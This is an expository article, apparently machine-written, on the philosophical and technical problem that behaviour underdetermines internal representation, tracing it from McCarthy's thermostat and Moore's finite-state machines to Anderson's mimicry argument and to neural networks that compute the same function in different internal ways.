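# Underdetermination of internal representation by behaviour in AI systems

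## Representation, behaviour and levels of description

The underdetermination of internal representation by behaviour is a problem in the philosophy of mind and in artificial intelligence (AI). Two systems can respond alike to every input and still work differently inside. Even someone who knows exactly how a system works may find several consistent accounts of what its internal states are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the general problem of whether evidence can settle what to believe to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who raised it for theories in physics early in the twentieth century, and to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who later extended it to all knowledge. The problem is also practical for present AI systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists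 detecting deception from a model's internals among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. Detecting deception this way requires some view of what the model's internal states mean.

### Vehicles and contents

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) begin by loosely defining a representation as a state inside an agent that has a meaning or stands in for something else. That something else may be part of the environment, another internal state, or a thing that does not exist, such as a unicorn. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state or structure that does the representing, from the content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content.

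The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* derives two research questions from this distinction. One is about structure, or which parts of a system do the representing. The other is about content, such as whether an image classifier represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers easily confuse the two because their usual word, "feature", can mean either a part of the system, such as a neuron, or the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

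A thermostat is a very simple example of the distinction. John McCarthy (1979) used it in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, partly to provoke people who thought that talk of machine beliefs was sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and leaves the heat as it is in between. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on. It also has no concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to the language of the person describing the device.

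The vehicles are easy to find. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes an old design in which a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates bends as the temperature changes and closes a switch at a set point. McCarthy's version needs two such points, one on each side of the setting, which divide the strip's positions into three ranges. These ranges are the vehicles, and the three sentences are their contents.

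An interpretation is a rule that systematically assigns contents to a system's internal states, inputs and outputs. For beliefs, McCarthy writes this rule as a predicate B(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*.

### Three readings of one thermostat

McCarthy's assignment looks obvious, but it has competitors.

| Position of the strip | About the room | About the sensor | About the furnace |
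|---|---|---|---|
| Past the cold contact | The room is too cold | The strip is too cold | The furnace should start |
| Between the contacts | The room is OK | The strip is OK | The furnace should stay as it is |
| Past the hot contact | The room is too hot | The strip is too hot | The furnace should stop |

The thermostat behaves the same way whichever interpretation an observer chooses, but the interpretation determines whether it has made a mistake. A thermostat beside a draughty window may start the furnace when the room is at the right temperature, because its strip is several degrees colder than the room. If the strip's position represents the room's temperature, the thermostat has a false belief. If it represents the strip's own temperature, the belief is true, and the fault lies with whoever hung the thermostat there. If it is an instruction to the furnace, it is neither true nor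 false. McCarthy mentions another assignment, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says that it is not clear which assignment is better.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty for minds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells his example, in which a dog causes a pattern of reflected light, which causes an image on the retina, which causes activity in the brain. A theory of content has to explain why that activity is about the dog and not about the light or the retina. In bad light, a horse may cause the same activity. The theory then also has to explain why the activity means "dog" and the horse is an error, when "dog or badly lit horse" fits the causes just as well.

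Measuring correlation more carefully does not help. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the information that one variable carries about another as mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X), the entropy, measures how uncertain X is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Let X be the position of the strip and Y its temperature. Anyone who knows Y also knows X, so H(X|Y) is zero and the mutual information is at its maximum, which no fact about the room can exceed. A rule that gave each state the content it carries most information about would therefore never rank the room above the strip or, by the same reasoning, a dog above a retina.

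Yetman therefore requires a representation to do more than carry information. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour towards the thing represented, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a walker's route does not depend on the ink, so the map does not represent it. These conditions rule out many accidental contents, but they don't obviously determine which column of the table is right, because the thermostat's behaviour bears on the room, the strip and the furnace at once.

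A thermostat's purpose might determine what its strip represents. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) argues that the strip has the function of measuring temperature because somebody put it there for that, and that it would seem to lose this function if people used the thermostat for something else. McCarthy is similarly practical about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so may help someone repair it. That is a good reason to describe the thermostat in terms of the room, but a weaker reason to think that the strip's position represented the room all along.

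### Behaviour, seen and unseen

In these debates, "behaviour" means the outputs a system gives, or would give, for every sequence of inputs, whether or not anyone has observed them.

Sequences matter because many systems have a memory. One example is McCarthy's thermostat, set to 20 degrees and treated as one system with the furnace. The heat is on if the room has warmed from 18 degrees to 20, and off if it has cooled from 22 to 20. The present reading is the same in both cases, so only the earlier readings account for the difference.

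A disposition includes what something would do in situations that never arise, so a glass that never falls is still fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine thought of such dispositions as physical states of the object, and he treated a speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree with a sentence in the same way. Yetman's notion of robust behaviour also covers situations that the system never meets. A test record, by contrast, is a finite and usually tiny sample. For example, a thermostat that reads whole degrees from 0 to 40 has 41 possible inputs at each moment, which makes about 13 quadrillion different sequences of ten readings.

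*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines the behavioural level of description by inputs and outputs alone, and notes that many different internal structures, computations and causal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A thermostat with a digital sensor and a chip could behave just like one with a metal strip at every temperature, so even a complete record of its behaviour would not show which mechanism it uses. McCarthy relied on this when he argued that the three beliefs he ascribed to thermostats vary less across all possible thermostats than the mechanisms that measure the temperature.

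McCarthy refused to define belief by behaviour, for two reasons. First, one mental quality can block the effects of another, as when a man thinks his companion is thick-headed but is too polite to say so. Second, a programmer may build a certain quality into a program to get a certain behaviour, but other designs would also have produced that behaviour, so the behaviour cannot define the quality.

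### Missing evidence and missing facts

Evidence underdetermines an answer when it fits more than one hypothesis, though only one may be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can rule out six oranges, but we cannot tell whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The shopping bag still holds a definite number of each, and anyone who opens it can count them. Later evidence will sometimes settle such a question. A stronger form of underdetermination is the claim that no possible evidence would.

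Indeterminacy is the different claim that no fact of any kind makes one of the rival interpretations the right one. Quine made this claim about translation, holding that two manuals for translating the same language could differ in more than style and both be correct. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that this indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and thinks the degree is probably not very high. Quine also thought that for some beliefs there is no fact about whether a person holds them. His example was belief in the essential nobility of man, which is hard to tell from lip service. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing in their actual or potential behaviour, would decide whether they hold such a belief. Quine did not think that most beliefs were like this, and held that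 a physical state makes the ascription of an ordinary belief true or false.

A thermostat's behaviour underdetermines its internal structure, but opening it shows whether it contains a metal strip or a chip. Opening it does not settle the question of content, which is whether the strip's position is about the room. Perhaps a fact outside the thermostat does. On teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren describe, this fact is historical, because a state represents whatever evolution or development gave it the function of indicating.

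Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment challenges teleosemantic theories, which hold that history fixes content. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a human being, with the same internal organisation but no past. On these theories the duplicate's states have no content, although no examination of its body would show any difference. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who defends a less strict version of the theory, accepts that the states have no content at first but holds that they gain it as the duplicate learns from success and failure. If Shea or the older teleosemantic theories are right, structure merely underdetermines content, because facts outside the structure settle it, but if no such facts exist, content is indeterminate.

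### One computer at four levels

A level of description is a choice of which states and variables to mention. *Computer Engineering*, a textbook by Gordon Bell and co-authors, distinguishes the levels of a computer by their components and the language that describes them. A part and its sub-parts belong to the same level if the same language describes both.

Take a computer that adds a tax to a price.

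- **Program:** one line sets the variable "total" to "price" plus "tax".
- **Machine code:** the processor works through a series of elementary instructions. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe the cycle for an instruction that adds the contents of register A to register B, a register being a small store inside the processor. The processor reads the instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on its arithmetic unit and stores the result.
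- **Logic gates:** there are no prices here and no instructions, only ones and zeros. To add two binary digits, one gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, which gives the sum digit, and another outputs 1 if both are, which gives the carry.
- **Transistors:** even the digits are gone. Voltages vary continuously, and they open and close paths for current.

All four descriptions are true of the same event. McCarthy observed that people working at one of these levels can ignore the one beneath it, because the values of the higher-level variables determine what happens next. A programmer can predict what a program will print without thinking about individual memory circuits.

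A description of a system in terms of beliefs and goals does not let an observer fully predict its behaviour, even when the underlying machinery is deterministic, but McCarthy thought such descriptions were still worth having. His example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it refuses to run a user's job, an observer might explain this by saying it believes that the user has exhausted his quota or has just had a turn. A technician can often test these explanations while knowing little about the code.

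Describing a system at several levels complicates the question of what its states represent. A variable in the program plainly represents the price, but it is less clear whether the voltages in the memory cell do too. One proposal, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls natural, is that the voltages inherit the content of the variable they realise. This requires an abstraction map, a rule specifying which lower-level states realise which higher-level ones.

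### Neural networks

In a neural network nobody writes the variables down. The network is an arrangement of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f might be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the last layer gives good answers. In a language model, the input is text converted to numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text.

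A layer of a thousand units turns every input into a list of a thousand numbers, a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) finds vehicles of representation at several scales: single neurons, whole layers and the activation space as a whole. According to Williams and colleagues, many researchers now think that a network encodes a feature as a direction in that space, spread over many neurons.

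Determining what an internal state represents is also hard. Early layers of an image network may act as edge detectors, while later ones respond to parts of objects. But Baker and colleagues point out that a similar cell in the visual cortex, which responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world or a bit of texture. The same ambiguity arises in the thermostat, which has far fewer states and could represent either the room or the strip.

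Networks can also be described at different levels. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places the multiplications by the weights, and the hardware that performs them, at the level of implementation, and what the network computes at higher levels. Williams and colleagues doubt that any one level is the network's true structure, and think the choice of level should depend on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, explain generalisation or detect deception.

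The problem divides into three questions. Why is meaning underdetermined at a given level, even for someone who knows every state and transition there? If an interpretation is right at one level, how far does it extend to the levels below? And does rich evidence remove the underdetermination? McCarthy expected that it would, and compared the interpreter to a codebreaker, who almost never finds two solutions unless the message is very short.

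## What behaviour reveals about hidden states

McCarthy's codebreaker has one message of fixed length to work from. Someone studying a machine can usually get more evidence by feeding it further inputs and recording the outputs. For machines with a finite number of states, mathematicians have worked out how much this helps.

A finite-state machine is a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) defines a common kind, the Mealy machine, by a set of states Q, a set of inputs I, a set of outputs O, a starting state and two rules:

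δ: Q × I → Q

λ: Q × I → O

For each state and input, δ gives the next state and λ gives the output. Suppose such a machine sits in a sealed box, and an observer can press its buttons and watch its lamp but cannot see its states or rules.

### Two machines with one behaviour

The box has two buttons, "step" and "wait". One machine that might be inside counts steps from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0.

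| State | On "step" | On "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to 1, lamp on | stay at 0, lamp off |
| 1 | go to 2, lamp off | stay at 1, lamp on |
| 2 | go to 3, lamp on | stay at 2, lamp off |
| 3 | go to 0, lamp off | stay at 3, lamp on |

Another has only two states.

| State | On "step" | On "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Even | go to Odd, lamp on | stay at Even, lamp off |
| Odd | go to Even, lamp off | stay at Odd, lamp on |

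If the first machine starts at 0 and the second at Even, the lamp does the same thing in both for every sequence of button presses.

Two states are equivalent if no sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them. Anyone who has the table can find the equivalent states by sorting. They first group the states that give the same output for each single input, which here gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. They then split any group whose members are sent to different groups by the same button, and repeat until nothing splits. Here "step" sends 0 and 2 to the group {1, 3}, and sends 1 and 3 to the group {0, 2}, so the sorting stops at once. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, and a machine with n states can have at most n groups. So if two states differ in behaviour, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will show it.

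Merging the equivalent states gives the minimal machine, which produces the same behaviour with the fewest possible states. For our box, this is the two-state machine. Two histories of button presses lead to the same state of a minimal machine exactly when every further sequence of presses produces the same outputs after both. This condition depends only on inputs and outputs, so two minimal machines with the same behaviour can differ only in the names of their states.

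The lamp therefore shows that something in the box distinguishes an odd number of steps from an even number, but it cannot show whether anything distinguishes two steps from four. The first machine does contain something that distinguishes two from four, and an engineer who opened the box might find it in a second relay.

The phrase "something in the box" does not specify which physical part is the vehicle. Two relays could encode the four counts as 00, 01, 10 and 11, where 1 means a closed relay. The second relay then stores whether the count is odd, and the first has no effect on the lamp. The relays could also encode the counts as 00, 01, 11 and 10, with the lamp lit when exactly one relay is closed. In that design, neither relay alone stores whether the count is odd. Both designs have the same table of states, so the table does not determine which part is the vehicle.

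### Moore's experiments

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an observer could learn about a machine's hidden states from its inputs and outputs. He proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine without some prior knowledge of it. For any such experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same results but behaves differently on some further input.

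The rival is easy to build. If the observer has pressed a thousand buttons, we can copy the real machine and add a counter that makes the lamp do the opposite of what it should from press 1,001 onwards. The new machine needs far more states than the real one, but it matches every recorded test. A subtler rival would change its behaviour only after a particular sequence that the observer never tried, as a combination lock does. An extreme rival is a lookup table that stores only the recorded answers. One more test can eliminate any of these rivals, but there will always be others that pass it.

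If the observer knows that the machine has at most n states, the number of candidates is finite, because each entry in the table names one of n states and one of the possible outputs. For two buttons and a lamp, there are 256 possible tables with two states and about 16.8 million with four. If two candidates differ in behaviour, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs separates them, because the rule above applies to the pair treated as one machine with 2n states. An observer who knows that the box has no more than four states, and who can restart it, therefore needs to try only the 128 sequences of seven presses. The results determine the minimal machine, and so the contents of the box up to renaming and merging of states.

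Without restarts, Moore had to assume that the machine can get from any state to any other, since otherwise an early press might make some states permanently unreachable. He also showed that an observer may be unable to find out which state a machine started in, even if the observer has its full table and no two of its states are equivalent. For example, a machine might have states X, Y and Z. Button *a* produces the same output from X and Y and leaves the machine in the same state, and button *b* does the same for X and Z. An observer who presses *a* first can never tell whether the machine began in X or Y, and one who presses *b* first can never tell whether it began in X or Z. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The problem mostly disappears with software, because an experimenter can make two copies and press a different button on each.

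### The price of a bound

Computer scientists have turned Moore's positive result into a practical method. In conformance testing, an engineer checks whether the box matches a specification, which describes the machine that should be inside. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently devised the best-known procedure, the W-method. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), it produces a finite list of tests such that any box that passes them all, and has no more states than the specification, will give the right output on all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

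*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* writes the list as

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

Each test is a sequence from P, then one from the middle set, then one from W. The sequences in P bring the specification to each of its states, and those in W distinguish those states from one another. The middle set contains every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, where k is the number of extra states the engineer allows for.

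For the two-state lamp machine with no extra states, the list reduces to three tests: wait-wait, step-step-wait and step-wait-wait. Passing these tests, which take eight presses in total, proves that a box with at most two states will always behave correctly. It doesn't prove this for a box with four states. A faulty counter whose lamp fails to light on the third step would pass all three tests, because none of them contains more than two steps.

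Allowing for extra states is expensive. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts the number of tests on the order of

|S|² · |I|^(e+1)

where |S| is the number of states in the specification, |I| the number of inputs and e the number of extra states. So each extra state multiplies the work by the number of inputs. With 10 input symbols, allowing for 5 extra states multiplies it by 100,000. A test run that took one second would now take about 28 hours, and with 10 extra states it would take more than 300 years. The same work argues that the exponential factor is unavoidable. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) points out that such methods are still far more efficient than an exhaustive search.

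Five extra states is a tiny allowance. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that every additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of extra states. If the specification has 100 states and the box contains one unexpected yes-or-no variable, there may be 100 extra states. With ten inputs, the W-method's factor is then 10¹⁰⁰. Every real computer has a finite number of states, so a bound always exists, but a single kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² of them. F. C. Hennie had already noticed the exponential growth in 1964. *New Fault Domains* proposes assumptions other than a limit on the number of states. Some of the machines they cover have exponentially many extra states, but the observer still has to know something about the inside of the box that its behaviour does not show.

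If a box responds differently to the same button presses after two different histories, those histories left it in different states, however many states it has. A test record can therefore prove that a system distinguishes between two histories, even if the observer has no bound on the number of states. The observer does need a bound to conclude that the system makes no other distinctions.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

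Psychologists faced a similar problem with people in the 1970s. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed subjects a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was from upright, the longer subjects took to answer. Some researchers took this to suggest that people rotate a picture in their heads. Others thought that people store visual information in a form closer to a set of sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, a picture represents spatial relations at least partly through its own spatial relations, while a description does not.

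John Anderson, a psychologist then at Yale, thought that behaviour could not settle the dispute. His starting point in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) was that a theory of representation predicts virtually nothing until it is combined with a theory of the processes that use the representation. He distinguished three kinds of process: encoding (E) turns a stimulus (S) into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response.

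Now take a second kind of representation, and let f be a translation that pairs each representation of the first kind with its own counterpart in the second. Anderson built a mimic by choosing new processes to fit:

E*(S) = f(E(S))

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

The mimic's transformation translates a representation back into the first format, applies the old transformation, and translates the result forward again. When the three processes run in sequence, each f meets an f⁻¹ and cancels it:

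D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S)))

The mimic therefore responds to every stimulus as the original does. It also goes through a matching series of internal steps, so it can reproduce the timing too if each step takes as long as the corresponding step in the original.

Anderson applied this to the tilted letters. In his picture model, a letter is a grid of ones and zeros. The model turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright and can be compared with a stored one. In his sentence-like model, an R is a list of six strokes with their shapes and lengths, and the direction from a central point to each main point. Turning the letter by ten degrees means changing each direction by ten degrees. Both models take more steps when the letter is tilted further. Changing the directions has the same effect as turning the grid, so the list doesn't have to be translated into a grid and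 back.

Anderson had a similar answer to a standard objection to inner pictures, which is that people who forget part of an image tend to lose a meaningful part. His picture model for a chess position uses several small overlapping pictures, with links and verbal labels. Each picture shows a coherent group of pieces, so losing one would mean losing a meaningful part of the position.

The construction works only if the new format keeps every difference that the old one kept, a condition Anderson called the preservation of internal distinctions. For example, a code that recorded only "an R, tilted" could not mimic the grid, because it would have lost the angle. This condition ties Anderson's argument to Moore's theorem. A model and its mimic have corresponding states and transitions, so they are the same machine with its states renamed, and Moore's observer cannot detect renaming. This did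 not trouble Anderson, who agreed with people who felt that the distinction between two such models becomes almost meaningless.

Anderson thought that other kinds of evidence could help. A theory with one code for everything is simpler, but a well-designed system tends to have special formats for the information it handles often. His example was the programming language INTERLISP, whose designers had added arrays and strings to its original lists because lists were too slow for some jobs. He found this a compelling reason to expect three codes in people rather than one. He thought such arguments might at best establish how many codes there are, but not what they are like. Only direct evidence from the brain could do that, and he considered it unlikely that anyone would find it.

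### The replies

Timing was the weak point of the general proof, which needs the mimic to translate, transform and translate back in the time that the original takes just to transform. Anderson assumed that the mimic's components could run faster, and admitted that better knowledge of physiology might rule this out. He added that in practice a simpler process usually turns up, as it did with the letters. One objection to the simpler process is that a system that stores directions as numbers could set an R upright with one large subtraction, so it would have no reason to go in small steps. Anderson replied that small steps are no more arbitrary for a number than for a picture. That seems right for his grid, since a program can also redraw a grid at any angle in one step.

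Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of inner pictures, accepted that a sentence-like model with the same reaction times was easy to devise (Pylyshyn, 1979), but he denied that all such models are equally good explanations. He proposed settling independently which operations are basic to the mind, then holding them fixed from one task to the next. An operation qualifies only if a person's knowledge and goals do not alter how it works. Holding the operations fixed prevents theorists from giving one of them a convenient speed for each new experiment.

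In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978) disputed the conclusions that Anderson drew from the theorem. He argued that one of Anderson's fallacies was to assume that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively. An experiment by Stephen Kosslyn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests how this might happen. People take longer to report a small feature of an imagined object than a large one, but only when they use imagery for the task. A coarse picture would blur small features, whereas nothing in a plain list of an animal's parts would make its claws harder to find than its back. The list could mimic the picture if someone added sizes and a rule that slows the search for small items, but only because these additions would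 copy the picture's limitations.

David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, examines how far timing can take us. He borrows an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 to the inputs 1 to 6. It might be calculating

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

or the same product plus (2n − n). The two procedures are weakly equivalent, which means that they give the same output for every input. They are not strongly equivalent, because their intermediate states do not match. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens inside it.

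Pylyshyn suggested testing such hypotheses by ranking a set of problems by how hard people find them, then comparing that with the ranking expected from each proposed procedure. He offered three measures of difficulty, and Buller finds trouble with each. Errors can't distinguish between procedures that match a person's outputs, because those procedures also produce the same mistakes. Counting the steps a person takes relies on people's reports of their own thinking, which are of doubtful reliability and don't reach the elementary steps. The third measure is time, but how long a procedure takes depends on the physical device that carries it out. Buller concludes that timing can favour one procedure over another only if each type of computational step corresponds to a definite type of process in the brain.

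Buller also argues against preferring one theory to another just because its procedure is simpler or more efficient. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1966), people saw a list of up to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that they kept searching to the end of the list even after finding the digit. If the brain is wasteful in such a simple task, a theory's inefficiency is weak evidence against it. Although Buller does not discuss Anderson, the same point weakens Anderson's appeal to efficiency.

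According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers have concluded that Anderson's equivalence is not very interesting, because any theory can fit any evidence if its defenders may add whatever assumptions they like. This is a little unfair to Anderson, who gave a recipe for the additional assumptions. In the letters example, the result was no more contrived than the original. The replies don't refute the recipe, but they do refute the inference from "both models fit" to "nothing could favour either". Even without timing, behaviour excludes any representation that loses a distinction the system demonstrably uses. Timing excludes more, once we know the basic operations and how long they take. That knowledge has to come from a source other than behaviour, and psychologists largely lacked it. It would be easy to get for Flanagan's computer, since anyone allowed to read the program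 could check whether the last step adds n or 2n − n.

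## Neural networks that behave alike but differ inside

Anyone who trains a neural network has a complete record of its parts and their activity, a kind of record that psychologists of the 1970s lacked. Researchers can train two networks to behave alike and then compare their internals. Moore's theorem helps little with this comparison because many networks keep no memory between inputs, so in Moore's terms they have only one state. The interesting differences between such networks lie in how they compute the output from the input, which the theorem does not constrain.

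### Reordering, sign flips and scaling

Some networks differ only in how their neurons are labelled. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give the example of exchanging two hidden neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, which changes the list of weights but leaves the function the same.

Signs can change too. Many networks pass each unit's sum through tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and constant reverses its activation, and reversing its outgoing weight v cancels the change:

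v · tanh(wx + b) = (−v) · tanh(−wx − b)

Three tanh units have 3! = 6 possible orders and 2³ = 8 possible choices of sign, which gives 48 equivalent settings of the weights. For a layer of 256 units, the number of orders alone has 507 digits. ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, allow infinitely many equivalent settings, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output.

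Comparing unit 17 of one network with unit 17 of another is therefore pointless. A useful comparison has to test whether the networks still differ when the order, sign and scale of their units are ignored.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If that number is 59, then 40 + 30 = 11. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and researchers have studied the trained networks closely.

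In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did it. Their network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which a mechanism called attention controls how much each part of the input contributes to the computation. The network placed each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is a whole-number multiple of 2π divided by the fixed number. It then added the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

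cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gave each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar transformer but fixed its attention so that both numbers always counted equally. They concluded that it used a different method. It also put the numbers on a circle, but then took the midpoint between them:

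cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. Hence the name "pizza". The midpoint's angle is half of what the network needs, but absolute values can double it, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by trying every possible input, without showing how the units carry it out. The final score is

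|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is a weakness because two numbers opposite each other on the circle have the centre as their midpoint, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the transformer with ordinary attention got them all right.

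The team also varied the strength of attention gradually between these two designs. The networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study.

These results were hard to reconcile with the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, defended the hypothesis by describing the networks more abstractly. Their description is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves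 remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. They argue that each group of neurons with the same spacing narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply than an exact remainder would, and that the network combines several such sets. The number of groups it needs grows only with the logarithm of the fixed number. They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention.

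On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, much as programmers can implement one search procedure with different data structures. This is compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues found.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock arises in practice. They grouped the first-layer neurons by spacing and examined the shape that the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers form in each group's activation space. The supposed clock networks, including the trained ones that Zhong and colleagues had published, produced a flat disc almost identical to that of the pizza networks. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both kinds of network. The evidence for two unrelated algorithms is now much weaker, although the networks did differ measurably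 in how their scores depended on the two numbers.

In one design, the network received the two numbers side by side, without attention or adding, and its first layer instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, and count both as members of one family. But the flattening removes information about which number came first, which the torus uses to distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. Since the order never affects the sum, testing a network's answers cannot reveal whether it records the order.

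Networks can use different numbers of neurons to run the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. A standard training method spread the computation over the equivalent of 154 equally active neurons and left about 84 nearly unused. When the team modified the method to give every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the equivalent number of equally active neurons rose to 254. Both versions used the same circle-based algorithm, with accuracy on new sums of 99.8% for the standard method and 97.6% for the modified one.

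This difference matters once someone alters the network. The spread-out networks were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle neurons. An observer who saw only either network's answers to addition problems would have little reason to expect these results.

### Two networks that draw one skull

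The addition networks mostly had circles in common. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference between two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Each network takes the position of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour on that grid. Each hidden unit also has an activation at every pixel, so its activity forms a picture too. These pictures let a researcher see how the skull takes shape layer by layer.

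One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights of the networks that drew the pictures and added units to them. Visitors had no target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error. The second network learned to draw what looks like exactly the same skull.

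The two networks had little in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides did not match until the output layer, and the 12 layers before it contained a patchwork of irregular patterns. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could make the mouth taller or close one eye, but the picture remained a skull. Varying one in the trained network smeared the picture in ways that made no sense.

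Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network compute what one shared part could, here the two halves of a face. "Entangled" means that changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it.

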